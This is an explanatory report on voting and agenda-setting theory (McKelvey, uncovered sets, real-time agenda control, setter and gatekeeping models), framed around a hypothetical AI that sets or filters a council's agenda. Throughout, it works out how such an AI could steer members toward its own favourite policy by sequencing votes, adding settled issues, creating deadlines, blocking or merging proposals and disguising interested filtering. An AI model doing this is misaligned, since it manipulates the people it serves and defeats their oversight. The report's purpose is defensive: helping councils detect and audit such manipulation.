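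If each change in the council example were limited to 10, the AI would need at least 12 votes to reach (80,0). With the same limit and a yolk of radius 2, the AI would need at least 105. Feld and colleagues suspect that such a limit eventually blocks outward movement when there are two issues but not when there are three or more, though they proved neither claim.

The argument is strongest for large bodies whose members decide independently, because these bodies are likely to have small yolks. It is much weaker for a committee of three. Unlike McKelvey's 1979 theorem, it also depends on members voting by distance, though Feld and colleagues expect the general pattern to hold for other preferences.

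The length of an agenda is also less of an obstacle for an AI than for a committee chair. A 16-vote agenda is impractical partly because it is hard to design, and software can do that work very easily. Members still have to vote 16 times, which they would probably object to in a council chamber but might accept on a phone app that asks for one tap at a time.

### What "chaos" means

Writers often call McKelvey's result the chaos theorem because majority voting can lead to any policy. Despite the name, the theorem does not imply that votes are random or that policy moves by itself. If the members are short-sighted and their preferences are fixed, the same agenda produces the same result every time. The theorem establishes which paths exist, but somebody still has to propose each step.

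In *Statistical Mechanics of Voting*, Meyer and Brown prove that a sequence of majority votes is chaotic in the mathematical sense exactly when the list of options contains a cycle. Suppose a body votes on an endless series of proposals from a fixed list, each against the current policy, and a clerk records every winner. If X, Y and Z form a cycle, the current policy can always either survive the next vote or lose to whichever of the other two beats it, so the number of possible records doubles with each vote. Without a cycle, policy can only move up a ranking until it reaches the top, and the number of possible records grows much more slowly. The results are unpredictable only to someone who doesn't know which proposals will come next, and an AI that chooses the proposals does know.

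Some political scientists took the theorems to mean that "anything can happen" and that a science of politics might be impossible. Fiorina and Shepsle (1980), in *Equilibrium, Disequilibrium, and the General Possibility of a Science of Politics*, reply that the gap between stable and unstable cases is smaller than it looks, because an unbeaten policy may not attract enough votes to replace another one. In one of their examples, four members choose among five options and a change needs three votes. Four of the options form a cycle, and every member ranks the fifth in the middle. Nothing beats the fifth option, but it only ties with each of the others, so the group will end up with it only if it was the default. Knowing that an unbeaten policy exists is therefore little help in predicting the result unless one also knows the default and the rules for making proposals.

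Majority voting can be chaotic without being what Ali and colleagues call manipulable, which means that the agenda setter can always find a change that both it and a majority prefer. If the council's default were (60,0), B's ideal point, every policy closer to the AI's favourite, (80,0), would be worse for both A and B, so the AI could not improve its position in one vote. McKelvey's theorem still guarantees a path to (80,0), but the AI would have to begin by proposing something further from (80,0) than the default. If the members adopted that proposal and then refused to hold any more votes, the AI would be worse off than if it had done nothing.

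## Allow for voters who look ahead

On the path to (80,0), A votes for (38,−36) in the second round because it is slightly better for A than (38,38). One round later the council adopts (80,0), which A likes much less than either. A member who had read the agenda to the end would have foreseen this, but the results so far assume that nobody looks ahead. How well looking ahead protects voters depends on whether the agenda setter must fix its proposals in advance, how many issues are open and when the voting has to stop.

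### Reasoning back from the last vote

Look-ahead voters use backward induction. They work out the last vote first, then treat each earlier vote as a choice between the final results it would lead to. Suppose the AI announces the agenda (38,38), (38,−36), (80,0) and cannot change it. In the last vote, members choose the policy they prefer, because no other vote follows.

| Policy that reaches the last vote | Result against (80,0) | Majority |
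|---|---|---|
| (20,20) | (20,20) | A and C |
| (38,38) | (38,38) | A and C |
| (38,−36) | (80,0) | B and C |

In the second round, a vote for (38,−36) is therefore in effect a vote for (80,0). A and C prefer both (20,20) and (38,38) to (80,0), so they reject (38,−36) whichever of the two it faces. The first round is then a choice between ending at (38,38) and ending at (20,20), and B and C choose (38,38). That outcome is 57 from the AI's favourite policy, not much closer than the default, which is 63 away.

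A single member who looks ahead can be enough to stop the AI. If only A looks ahead, A votes against (38,−36), C opposes it anyway, and the council keeps (38,38). If only C looks ahead and knows that the others don't, C joins A in rejecting (38,38) in the first round, and the default survives all three votes. B would have no reason to interfere, because B much prefers (80,0) to the default.

Feld and colleagues note that, to reason this way, members must know which proposals on the agenda beat which others. A council can get the full list of proposals by requiring the AI to publish it before the first vote, but the council also needs a good idea of its members' preferences.

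### What a fixed agenda can reach

X covers Y if X beats Y and everything that beats X also beats Y. The default covers (80,0) because A and C like (80,0) less than the default and, as the previous section showed, less than every policy that beats the default.

Shepsle and Weingast's *Uncovered Sets and Sophisticated Voting Outcomes with Implications for Agenda Institutions* (1984) studies what majorities decide when everyone acts strategically. Its best-known result is that, under the amendment procedure, a fixed agenda can lead look-ahead voters only to policies that the default does not cover.

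To see why, suppose the final result, W, would lose to the default in a direct vote. The members must have abandoned the default because keeping it would have led to some later proposal, Z, that beats it. W must also beat Z to be the final result. Since Z beats the default but not W, the default does not cover W. The agenda setter can therefore get W by proposing W first and Z second. A longer list of proposals would not add to the results the setter can get.

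Miller introduced covering to voting theory in 1980. The uncovered set contains the policies that no other policy covers. *The uncovered set and its applications* (Bianco, Kam and colleagues, 2017) lists the properties that Miller proved. The set is never empty, and if there is a stable winner, it contains only that policy. It also contains no policy that the members would unanimously replace with another. Each policy in it beats every other policy either directly or through one intermediate policy.

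If look-ahead voters must vote on every policy on a list under the amendment procedure, the result is always in the uncovered set. Banks (1985), in *Sophisticated voting outcomes and agenda control*, showed that the limit can be even tighter, because some uncovered policies may not win under any order. But an AI that writes the list has more room, because it can omit a policy that would have covered its target. It only has to avoid targets that the default covers.

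McKelvey (1986), in *Covering, Dominance, and Institution-Free Properties of Social Choice*, found that the uncovered set contains the results of three different institutions, including two-candidate elections and cooperation in small committees. He also limited its size. A policy covers everything more than four yolk radii further from the yolk's centre than itself. The proof takes two steps, each using the previous section's limit on a single vote:

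1. Anything that beats X is at most two radii further out than X.
2. If Y is more than four radii further out than X, it is therefore more than two radii further out than anything that beats X, and loses to all of it. Y also loses to X itself.

The uncovered set therefore lies within four yolk radii of the centre, and a fixed agenda can move look-ahead voters at most four radii further out than the default. For the five-member council, whose yolk radius is about 1.9, that distance is less than 8. For A, B and C, the limit is about 74 from the centre. The point (80,0) is only about 65 from the centre, so this bound does not rule it out, but testing directly whether it is covered does.

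### How loose the limit is in a small council

The AI cannot get (80,0) from a fixed agenda under the amendment procedure, but it can get close. Suppose it lists (65,11) first and (20,−19) second. The table gives the squared distances.

| Policy | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| (20,20) | 800 | 2000 | 2000 |
| (65,11) | 4346 | 146 | 6626 |
| (20,−19) | 761 | 1961 | 6641 |

In a direct vote, A and C would choose the default over (65,11). But if they do so in the first round, the default then loses to (20,−19), which A and B prefer. If the council accepts (65,11) instead, it wins the second vote, because B and C prefer it to (20,−19). The first vote therefore decides whether the final outcome is (65,11) or (20,−19). C likes both far less than the default but likes (65,11) very slightly more than (20,−19), so B and C pass it. The outcome is 19 from the AI's favourite.

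C's margin is only about 0.1 in distance, and C might not act on it. The AI could instead offer (60,9), which would raise C's margin to nearly 3 and leave the AI 22 from its favourite. The threat relies on A and B preferring (20,−19) to the default, but each does so by less than 1, and that margin is harder to widen.

All three members would rather have (57,3) than (65,11). Looking ahead doesn't help them get it, because it isn't on the ballot.

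The AI needs to know how its members vote. Short-sighted members would reject (65,11), then accept (20,−19), and the AI would gain almost nothing. To move them to (65,11), the AI would have to reverse the list.

Feld and colleagues expect the limit to be severe in larger bodies, which usually have smaller yolks. According to them, Shepsle and Weingast thought the limit was loose and that an agenda setter could typically get a result at or near its favourite, but Shepsle and Weingast's examples had only three voters.

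The limit also disappears under some other procedures. Ordeshook and Schwartz (1987), in *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes*, object that the theory assumed amendment agendas, though actual agendas, notably in Congress, are often of other types. The successive procedure, for example, stops at the first proposal to pass. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023, the published version of their 2022 paper) explains that an agenda setter using this procedure can reach the end of any majority path by listing the path's proposals in reverse order.

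For the council, the AI would list (80,0), then (38,−36), then (38,38). The members reason as follows:

1. If they reject the first two, B and C will pass (38,38) over the default.
2. If they reject only (80,0), A and B will therefore pass (38,−36) to avoid (38,38).
3. The first vote is therefore between (80,0) and (38,−36), and B and C choose (80,0).

The AI gets its favourite policy in a single vote, with every member looking ahead. A and C would both have preferred no change.

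### The uncovered set in legislatures

Bianco, Jeliazkov and Sened (2004), in *The Uncovered Set and the Limits of Legislative Action*, introduced a practical way to estimate the uncovered set. They lay a grid over the policy space, compare each point with every other, and remove a point if another point beats both that point and everything that point beats. They then repeat the test with a finer grid to locate the boundary more precisely. A council could run the same test, starting from its own default, to find out which outcomes a fixed agenda can reach.

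Estimates of the uncovered set's size vary a great deal. For an experiment, Bianco and colleagues designed two five-member committees that differed only in the position of one member. The uncovered set filled about 64% of the area containing the policies that no other policy beats unanimously in the first committee, and 18% in the second. The set they estimated for the US Senate's 1974 votes on education was small and lay well away from the Democratic leadership's bill on racial integration, even though the Democrats held the majority.

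The set can change a lot with the electoral rules, as it did in the Israeli parliament. Before 1996 the set there was a single point, because the Labor Party's position was a stable winner. Israel then introduced a separate ballot for prime minister, small parties gained seats, and the set grew, although voters' positions had barely moved. Bianco and colleagues add that parties with different numbers of seats produce a stable winner fairly often. Party blocs can therefore make a parliament easy to steer or protect it completely from steering.

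Miller's *In Search of the Uncovered Set* (2007) examines why some of the sets in the 2004 estimates were unexpectedly large and why their location seemed sensitive to small shifts in party sizes. An estimate from the last session may therefore be a poor guide to the next one.

### Choosing each proposal after the last vote

So far, the look-ahead voters have known the whole agenda. Feld and colleagues assumed that members have no real alternative to voting without looking ahead if an agenda setter reveals its proposals one at a time. But members who know the agenda setter's preferences can predict its next proposal. Ali and colleagues studied this case, in which the agenda setter has real-time control and neither it nor the voters can commit to future actions.

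In their example there are four policies, and the agenda setter ranks them w, x, y, z. The default is z, its least favourite. Three voters rank the policies like this:

| | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice | z | x | y |
| Second choice | w | y | z |
| Third choice | x | z | w |
| Fourth choice | y | w | x |

Majorities prefer y to z, x to y and w to x. All three voters prefer z to w, so z covers w, and no fixed agenda under the amendment procedure can lead look-ahead voters from z to w. The best outcome the agenda setter can get is x, by listing x first and y second.

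With real-time control and three rounds, the agenda setter gets w. It always proposes its favourite improvement, the policy it likes best among those that a majority prefers to the current default. It proposes y when the default is z, x when the default is y, and w when the default is x. The table shows the final result for each default and number of rounds left.

| Current default | One round left | Two rounds left | Three rounds left |
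|---|---|---|---|
| z | y | x | w |
| y | x | w | w |
| x | w | w | w |
| w | w | w | w |

With three rounds left, the voters choose between y and z. If they accept y, the result will be w, and if they keep z, it will be x. Voters 1 and 3 prefer w to x, so they vote for y. They face the same choice between w and x in the other two rounds and pass those proposals as well.

The voters lose because they cannot vote to keep z. They can only reject the current proposal, and the agenda setter will then make another that a majority prefers to z. A fixed agenda limits the setter's ability to do this, because the setter cannot change later proposals after a rejection.

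The agenda setter does not need to know whether these voters look ahead. Short-sighted voters would accept y, x and w in turn, because each beats the one before it. The two-proposal agenda for (65,11), by contrast, worked only on voters who look ahead.

### The condition for complete control

Theorem 1 of Ali and colleagues covers a finite list of policies with no ties in anyone's preferences. A decision is manipulable if, for every policy except the agenda setter's favourite, there is another that both the agenda setter and a majority prefer to it. Under the theorem, if the number of rounds is at least one less than the number of policies, the agenda setter gets its favourite from every default, in every equilibrium, exactly when the decision is manipulable. An equilibrium here is a set of strategies in which nobody could do better by acting differently at any stage, and each voter votes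 as if their vote were decisive.

The proof works backwards:

1. In the last round, the agenda setter proposes its favourite improvement on the default, and it passes.
2. With two rounds left, rejection leads to the favourite improvement on the default. The agenda setter can therefore get any final result that beats this improvement and that the last round can produce. The best of these is the favourite improvement on the favourite improvement, which it gets by making the same proposal as it would in the last round.
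3. Each extra round adds one more improvement to the chain. The agenda setter likes every policy in the chain better than the one before it, so no policy can appear twice, and the chain must stop.
4. The chain stops only at a policy with no improvement. If the decision is manipulable, the only such policy is the agenda setter's favourite.

If the decision is not manipulable, some other policy has no improvement. If that policy is the default, it stays in place no matter how many rounds there are.

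Ali and colleagues extend the theorem to continuous policies, such as budgets. With enough rounds, the agenda setter can get as close as it likes to its favourite policy. This version also requires voters to break ties consistently.

The agenda setter may not need to use all the rounds. In the example, it could propose w straight away. The voters would accept, because rejecting it would still leave two rounds and lead to x. The minutes would then record a single vote, and an auditor would need to know how many more proposals the AI could have made.

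Standing orders help less against real-time control than against a fixed agenda. Ali and colleagues find the same result under real-time control whether a successful proposal becomes the new default or ends the voting. The rule that the default enters last protects the council from (80,0) on a single bill, but it may fail if the AI can bring several bills before the policy takes effect, because each bill then counts as a round.

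### Two issues, three issues and money

With one issue, once the policy is between the median member's ideal point and the agenda setter's favourite, the setter can't win a majority for any change it prefers. Suppose an AI whose favourite is 80 sets the agenda for the five members who want transport changes of 0, 10, 30, 40 and 60. If the default is 30, the AI can't move it. If the default is 0, the AI can get 59 in one vote, because the median member's ideal point, 30, is slightly closer to 59 than to 0, but it can't get any further.

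With two issues, the condition always fails when the agenda setter's favourite lies outside the area that the members' ideal points enclose. The AI's favourite on the example council, (80,0), lies outside that area, so the AI does not have complete control. Starting from the default of (20,20), its favourite improvements are as follows.

| Rounds available | Final result, approximately | Distance from (80,0) |
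|---|---|---|
| 1 | (28,0) | 52 |
| 2 | (53,20) | 34 |
| 3 | (57,0) | 23 |
| 4 | (60,3) | 20.3 |
| 5 | (60,0) | 19.9 |

The path ends very close to B's ideal point, where no single vote can improve the AI's position. The AI still does much better than the default, but slightly worse than with the fixed agenda that gave it (65,11).

A third issue changes this. Ali and colleagues prove that with three or more issues and members who vote by distance, the decision is manipulable unless the ideal points are arranged in a special way. With exactly three issues, the decision is manipulable if no four ideal points, counting the agenda setter's, lie in one plane. Ideal points drawn at random almost surely meet this condition.

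Suppose the council is at (60,0), where the AI was stuck, and the AI adds the library budget. The AI, B and C want no change to libraries, which is also the default, while A wants 30 more. The AI then proposes an extra 61 for transport, 2 for parks and 3 for libraries.

| | Squared distance to (60,0,0) | Squared distance to (61,2,3) |
|---|---|---|
| A, at (0,0,30) | 4500 | 4454 |
| B, at (60,0,0) | 0 | 14 |
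| C, at (0,60,0) | 7200 | 7094 |
| AI, at (80,0,0) | 400 | 374 |

The proposal gives A some library money and C some parks money, and in return both accept a little more for transport. It passes over B's opposition, although the default was exactly what B wanted. The four ideal points do not lie in one plane, so with enough further rounds the AI can get as close as it likes to (80,0,0).

The general proof uses the same kind of trade. Through any policy there is a plane at right angles to the direction of the agenda setter's favourite. A small step of length s within this plane adds only s² to the agenda setter's squared distance from its favourite, so it loses very little. A majority will support some such step, because the ideal points are too irregular for the members' wishes to cancel out in pairs. The agenda setter then tilts the step slightly towards its favourite, which more than makes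 up for the loss and keeps the majority.

An AI can therefore gain by adding an issue that already seems settled. Ali and colleagues make this point about decisions on one or two issues, where the agenda setter benefits from adding the second issue even if the default on it is already the setter's favourite outcome. A clause may therefore deserve scrutiny even if the AI has nothing to gain from it directly.

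The theorem holds even if the members nearly agree and the agenda setter's favourite is far away, whereas the reach of a fixed amendment agenda shrinks to nothing as the members' ideal points come together. But each favourite improvement beats the policy before it, so the previous section's minimum number of votes is also a minimum number of rounds. If the members nearly agree, that number could be impractically large.

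The process is shorter when the vote is about dividing money. Suppose the council has 60 thousand to divide, the default is (20,20,20), and any unallocated money goes to a reserve that the AI's operator controls. The AI's favourite outcome is everything in the reserve. For simplicity, all shares are in whole thousands.

| Rounds available | A | B | C | Reserve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 21 | 0 | 18 |
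| 2 | 22 | 0 | 1 | 37 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 57 |

In each row, two members get one thousand more than in the row above, and the third gets nothing. With three rounds, B accepts 1 and C accepts 2 because rejecting the first proposal would leave them with 0 and 1. With smaller units, almost all the money would go to the reserve.

Ali and colleagues prove that this kind of decision is manipulable under any voting rule that gives no member a veto. If a proposal needs q of n votes, the agenda setter needs n/(n − q) rounds, rounded up. Three rounds are enough under any rule that requires up to two-thirds of the votes, including simple majority. Requiring 30 of 35 votes raises the number only to seven.

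They also show that any decision becomes manipulable if the agenda setter can combine it with payments between the participants. In equilibrium, the agenda setter does not have to pay anyone. The policy may also be wasteful. In their model of public projects, the agenda setter gets every project approved, including those that cost more than they are worth, and shifts all the costs to the voters.

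### Binding the AI in advance

The fixed agenda gave the AI a better result than real-time control because it made a threat credible. C accepted (65,11) only because the next proposal would have been (20,−19). With real-time control, the AI would have no reason to propose (20,−19) after a rejection, since it could get (28,0) instead. C would know this and reject (65,11).

Ali and colleagues illustrate the same problem by changing the majority preferences in their four-policy example so that x has no improvement. The agenda setter could then get w from a fixed agenda of w followed by y. With real-time control it gets only x, because voters know that if they rejected w, it would propose x instead of y.

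An agenda setter would do best if it could commit to a response for each way the votes might go. It could then get its favourite among all the policies that a majority path can reach, which by McKelvey's theorem include almost every policy. For the council, the setter could commit to always proposing the next step after the current default on the path (20,20), (38,38), (38,−36), (80,0). With three rounds, rejecting the first proposal would delay the process by a round, so the council would end at (38,−36). B and C prefer (80,0), so they accept each proposal in turn.

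Members might doubt that a committee chair would stick to such a rule. An AI's operator could publish the code and promise not to change it. This would make the threat believable, even though such transparency is usually a safeguard. Before welcoming a published agenda rule, a council should run it against its members' preferences to see which outcome it leads to.

### Deadlines

All these results assume that voting stops after a known number of rounds. In the last round, the agenda setter can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer. Without a last round, voters have to consider what the setter would propose next.

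Ali and colleagues return to w, x, y and z to show the difference. In the open-ended version, voting ends only when the agenda setter proposes the current default or the voters reject a proposal:

- If x is the default, the agenda setter proposes w, and it passes.
- If y is the default, accepting x would therefore lead to w. A majority prefers y to w, so the voters reject both x and w.
- If z is the default, the agenda setter can get y but nothing better.

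With three rounds, the agenda setter got w from the same starting point. More generally, for a finite list of policies without ties, extra rounds never hurt the agenda setter if their number is limited, but with unlimited rounds it does no better than with one. In the council example, an AI with no deadline could not do better than about (28,0).

The agenda setter therefore benefits from a deadline and may have reason to create one. Ali and colleagues suggest that it could provoke a crisis, or attach its proposal to something that must pass by a certain date, such as a debt ceiling increase. An uncertain deadline restrains the setter only while the date remains uncertain. When money is at stake, three rounds' notice of the deadline is enough to restore the setter's full control under majority rule. If an AI sets the agenda, someone else should decide when voting closes and whether the council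 can reopen the question.

### What members know and whether they can cooperate

The model assumes that everyone knows everyone else's preferences, including the agenda setter's. Members of a real council may not know an AI's favourite policy, and then they cannot predict its replies. Ali and colleagues suspect that the result for voters with limited foresight depends on how that foresight is limited and whether it varies from voter to voter.

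They also leave open how much voting blocs would weaken the agenda setter. In the council, A and C could agree to reject every proposal, since both would be far better off with the default, (20,20), than with (60,0). But with one round left, the AI would offer (28,0), which is about 0.3 closer to A's ideal point than the default is. If C expects A to accept, C will do slightly better in the round before by voting for a proposal that leads to (53,20), and the agreement then breaks down in earlier rounds too. To keep the agreement, A would have to turn down that gain of 0.3 and so avoid a final result about 32 further from A's ideal point than the default.

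## Measure what filtering proposals can do

An AI can decide which of the members' proposals reach a vote even if it never writes a proposal or chooses the order of votes. How much power this gives it depends on whether members can amend the proposals it lets through. If they can't, the AI can admit one proposal and block its rivals, which leaves the council with a take-it-or-leave-it offer. If they can, the AI has only gatekeeping power, meaning it decides whether a subject comes up at all.

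### One offer against the default

Suppose the council votes only on its total extra spending, in thousands. A wants 0, B and C each want 60, the AI's favourite total is 100, and the default is 40. If members could propose freely, they would settle on 60, the median position.

Now the AI puts one total to the vote and nobody can amend it. The default is 20 below what B and C want, so they will accept any total up to 20 above what they want. The AI offers 80 and wins by two votes to one. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) analyses this kind of offer and assumes that an indifferent voter votes yes. A cautious AI would offer 79. Either way, B and C gain almost nothing and A ends up much worse off.

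The result changes with the default.

| Default | Highest total B and C accept | Result of one offer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 120 | 100 |
| 20 | 100 | 100 |
| 40 | 80 | 80 |
| 50 | 70 | 70 |
| 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 80 | 80 | 80 |

The worse the default is for B and C, the more the AI gets, until it reaches its favourite. Once the default is at 60 or above, no higher total can pass. Romer and Rosenthal prove that the pattern holds for any single-peaked preferences. A voter who prefers 80 to 40 must have a favourite above 40, so they like 20 even less than 40. So lowering the default never loses votes for a higher proposal.

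An AI that maximised spending would go further and get 120 from a default of 0, although all three members would prefer either 100 or 60. Romer and Rosenthal describe the same outcome with a highway department that wants to replace a bridge. The worse the old bridge is, the more voters will pay for a new one, even though the best size for the new bridge shouldn't depend on the state of the old one. If the old bridge is bad enough, the department gets approval for a bridge that every voter thinks is too expensive.

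This makes some rules that look thrifty risky. In the 1970s the US Congress considered making federal programmes justify their budgets from zero every five years. Romer and Rosenthal warned that a default of zero strengthens an agency that controls the proposal if legislators would never let its programme end. If the council made all extra spending lapse each year unless renewed, the default would fall from 40 to 0 and the AI's result would rise from 80 to 100.

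Ali and colleagues showed that real-time control of the agenda over several issues can make the default irrelevant. On a single issue, extra rounds give the setter no more power, so when an AI makes offers about one quantity, the default is the first thing to examine.

All this assumes that the AI knows what members want. Suppose it thinks there is a 70% chance that B and C want 60 and a 30% chance that they want only 50. An offer of 60 is then sure to pass. An offer of 80 passes 70% of the time and otherwise leaves 40 in place, for an average of 68. If the AI can try again after a defeat, it does better by offering 80 first and then 60, for an average of 74. An uncertain agenda setter should therefore lose some votes and lower its offer after each defeat.

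### School budgets in Oregon

Oregon offered a good test because its school districts had very different defaults for reasons that had little to do with current officials. A district's default was the amount it could levy without a vote, which was based on its 1916 level and grew by 6% a year. To levy more, officials had to propose a budget and win a majority in a referendum. If officials used the default as a threat, districts with low defaults should have proposed more. If the median voter decided the budget, the default should have made no difference.

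Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal (1982), in *If at First You Don't Succeed*, studied 111 districts that held budget votes in 1971. They controlled for household income, the tax cost to each household and the number of students per family. They estimated that a district needed about $211 per student to keep its schools open. Districts with default budgets just below this figure proposed budgets 14.3% higher than districts just above it did. The threat of closure was real, since several districts had failed to pass a budget and closed their schools for months.

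Above $211, though, proposals were nearly 2% higher when the default was 10% higher, while the simple model predicts they would be lower. Ladha and colleagues point out that a higher default can raise or lower the proposal when officials don't know who will vote. Their results are good evidence that a threat of closure raises budgets, but weaker evidence for the smooth pattern in the table above.

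Voters acted on the default they believed in. State aid averaged $229 per student and was part of the default, but voters acted almost as if it did not exist. If they had taken it into account, nearly every district would have been above the closure threshold. An AI that writes the briefing for a vote describes the default as well as the proposal, so someone should check its account of what happens if members vote no.

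Officials did not weigh the risk of defeat carefully. Of the 111 districts, 69 passed a budget at the first vote, 25 at the second, 13 at the third and 4 at the fourth. Voting no did not reliably bring a better offer. Among the 42 districts that lost the first vote, 16 proposed the same budget again, three asked for more, and only ten cut their proposal by more than 2%. Ladha and colleagues suggest that more supporters turned out the second time, and that some opponents changed their votes as closure came nearer.

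In 1987 the state changed the default. Under the new "safety net", a district that lost its vote could keep its previous levy. Education Week (1989) reported that about 100 of Oregon's 303 districts had no permanent tax base and had to ask voters for money every year. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal (2017), in *The twilight of the setter*, found that the change sharply limited officials' ability to win large budgets by threatening voters with the default. This is stronger evidence than the 1971 comparison between districts, because the rule changed while officials kept their monopoly on proposals.

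Some agenda setters use their power more than others. Romer and Rosenthal, with Vincent Munley, compared 544 New York districts in *Economic Incentives and Political Institutions* (1992). Large districts behaved more like budget-maximisers, while small ones proposed roughly what the median voter wanted. Rosenthal (2012), in *The Setter Model*, concedes that the theory puts "enormous, restrictive structure" on politics. The model is safer for predicting which defaults are dangerous than for predicting the size of a budget.

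### Blocking without proposing

In 1983 Arthur Denzau and Robert Mackay analysed a committee that can block a subject but cannot stop the full body from amending whatever it releases. If the AI has only this power, members will amend any proposal it lets through until it reaches 60. The AI will therefore block everything if the default is closer to 100 than 60 is. It will do so for any default between 60 and 140, although two of the three members want 60.

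Compare this with a veto, under which members first agree on a change and the AI then accepts it or keeps the default.

| Default | One offer, no amendments | Gatekeeping alone | Veto alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 80 | 60 | 60 |
| 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| 110 | 100 | 110 | about 90 |
| 130 | 100 | 130 | about 70 |
| 150 | 100 | 60 | 60 |

Gatekeeping alone never moves policy towards 100 beyond what members want, but it can hold policy a long way from the median. Its worst result comes at a default of 130. Everyone, including the AI, would prefer 100, but the AI cannot offer 100 without also allowing members to amend it to 60. It therefore blocks the subject, and policy stays at 130. Under a veto, members would propose 71, and the AI would accept because 71 is slightly closer to its favourite than 130 is. All four would be better off than at 130.

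### Whether anyone adopts a pure gate

Crombez, Groseclose and Krehbiel use this comparison to object to the theory in *Gatekeeping*. They show that a body does better to give the same agent a veto instead of gatekeeping rights, so a body that writes its own rules has no obvious reason to grant those rights. They also surveyed government institutions and found that formal gatekeeping rights are rare or don't exist.

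One reply is that a body can have the power to block proposals without a rule that grants it. The Congressional Research Service's *The Discharge Rule in the House* explains that committees of the US House of Representatives generally don't have to report on the bills they receive, so they can normally block a bill by doing nothing. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because House rules also give members a way to bypass the committee.

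Shepsle and Weingast give a better reply in *The Institutional Foundations of Committee Power* (1987). They argue that a committee can block bills because of its power in the last stage of lawmaking, the conference that reconciles the House and Senate versions. Committee members can change or kill a bill there, so colleagues gain little by forcing it out of committee early.

The model also assumes that voting takes no time or effort. A body that receives thousands of submissions cannot debate them all, and it may give up some control to save time. It may also want specialists to study a subject, which they have less reason to do if everyone else rewrites their work. Organizations usually install AI filters for the same reasons. A council that wants help with its inbox can therefore end up with a gatekeeper it never decided to appoint, even though formal gatekeeping rights are rare.

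### Party gatekeeping in the US House

Gary Cox and Mathew McCubbins argued that the majority party's leaders in the House use their control of the committees and the schedule to keep bills that most of the party opposes from reaching a vote. To test this, they counted how often a bill passed against the votes of most of a party's members. Over more than a century, this happened to the majority party on only a few per cent of final votes, and to the minority party many times as often.

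A low rate may also mean that the party rarely needs to block bills. In the model, a majority party whose typical member wants 100, in a House whose median is 60, needs to block bills only when the default lies between 60 and 140. If few existing policies lie in that range, the party would rarely lose even if every bill got a vote. The votes that took place are not enough to tell which explanation is right, because the evidence lies in the bills that never got a vote.

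In *A Direct Test of Legislative Gatekeeping*, Thieme could study those bills only because the legislatures of Iowa, Nebraska and Wisconsin record lobbying organisations' positions on bills whether or not the bills reach the floor. Thieme used these positions to estimate where existing policy stood on both the blocked bills and the others, and found substantial gatekeeping, some of it along party lines and some not.

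### Discharge petitions

Since 1924, House members have been able to use a discharge petition to force a vote on a bill that a committee or the leadership is holding back. The petition needs signatures from 218 of the 435 members. According to ABC News' *Discharge petition on 2nd Epstein files bill secures 218 signatures* (2026), it then waits at least seven legislative days, after which a signer must call it up and the Speaker has two more legislative days to act. The House votes on the motion to discharge before it can consider the bill.

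Fewer than 4% of discharge petitions have collected enough signatures since 1935, according to the Washington Examiner's *How the once-rare 'discharge petition' is frustrating House GOP leadership* (2026). Brookings (2016) also describes far more failures than successes, but adds that the threat of a petition can push leaders to act, so the count of successes understates the rule's effect.

The 218 members who could pass a bill could also sign a petition for it, so the arithmetic alone doesn't explain the failures. But signatures are public, and leaders treat signing as disloyalty. "Nobody should ever sign a discharge petition if you're in the majority," Virginia Foxx, who chairs the House Rules Committee, told the Washington Examiner. Shepsle and Weingast's conference stage is a further deterrent, because a member who angers leaders by signing may still see the committee rewrite the bill.

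The House elected in 2024 fits this account. Its majority was one of the slimmest in the chamber's history, so a discharge petition needed only a handful of defectors. By June 2026, eight of 23 petitions had reached 218 signatures, and six of the measures had passed the House. A petition for a veterans' benefits bill reached 218 in September (Roll Call, *Veterans benefit bill gets 218 signatures on discharge petition*, 2026). All 214 Democrats and four Republicans signed another, which ABC News covered in November. The four Republicans were about to leave Congress and had little to fear from their leaders.

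Getting a vote also doesn't guarantee that a measure becomes law. Of the six measures that had passed the House by June, one had become law, the act that ordered the release of the Jeffrey Epstein files. Just Security's *The Epstein Files and the Seven Member Rule* counts two more that became law from the previous Congress, on disaster tax relief and Social Security.

Blocking amendments can also drive members to sign a petition. Bloomberg Government's *Influence shrinks as House limits members' power to change bills* reports on a Republican health bill that leaders brought to the floor under a closed rule, which allows no amendments. Representative Nancy Mace thought the closed rule might have pushed some Republicans to sign a petition on health insurance subsidies. By refusing amendments, the leadership may have lost control of the subject.

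### Shortlists and mergers

An AI filter becomes more powerful as more proposals come in. If the default is 40 and the only submission is 60, the AI can let it through or keep the default. If residents have submitted every total from 41 to 100, the AI can admit only 79, which gives it almost the same power as writing the offer. Language models make it easy to submit proposals, so a filter that was nearly harmless with ten proposals a month may not be with a thousand.

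Requiring a shortlist of several options does not solve this. The AI can shortlist totals of 79 and 95. All three members prefer 79 to 95, and B and C prefer 79 to the default, so 79 wins even though the vote appears to offer a choice. The list is fair only if it includes the totals closest to what the middle of the council wants.

Merging proposals can remove the one that would have won, even if none is rejected. Suppose the submissions are 55, 60, 65 and 79. All four raise spending, so an AI could group them as "increases" and choose 79 to represent the group. The Italian Senate's tool for grouping similar amendments does a version of this sorting, and the risk lies in who picks the representative. Two proposals are duplicates only if no member would ever vote differently on them, which is not true of 60 and 79. A simple safeguard is to ask each submitter whether the merged text still contains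 their proposal, and to separate the texts if anyone objects.

### Telling an honest filter from an interested one

An honest filter applies rules that do not depend on which way a proposal would move policy. It may reject a proposal that arrived late, exceeds the council's powers or repeats an earlier one. An interested filter blocks proposals that it opposes and that would otherwise pass, but from outside it can look the same as an honest one.

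Suppose the default is 80 and nine submissions arrive, for totals of 15, 25, 35 and so on up to 95. Four of them, 45, 55, 65 and 75, would beat the default. An AI whose favourite is 100 needs to block only those four. It can admit the other five, which all lose, and the minutes will show that the council considered five alternatives and kept its budget every time. An AI that blocked four of the nine at random would have a 1 in 126 chance of blocking exactly those four. But an auditor can notice this only by knowing what members think of the blocked proposals, which they never voted on.

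The records that a council keeps therefore decide what an audit can find.

| Record | What an auditor can check |
|---|---|
| Every submission in its original wording, with its time of arrival | Whether any proposal disappeared or changed |
| The rule the AI applied to each blocked or merged proposal | Whether another reader would apply it the same way |
| Each submitter's answer to a merger | Whether the texts were really duplicates |
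| Members' views on a random sample of submissions, collected before filtering | Whether the blocked proposals would have passed |

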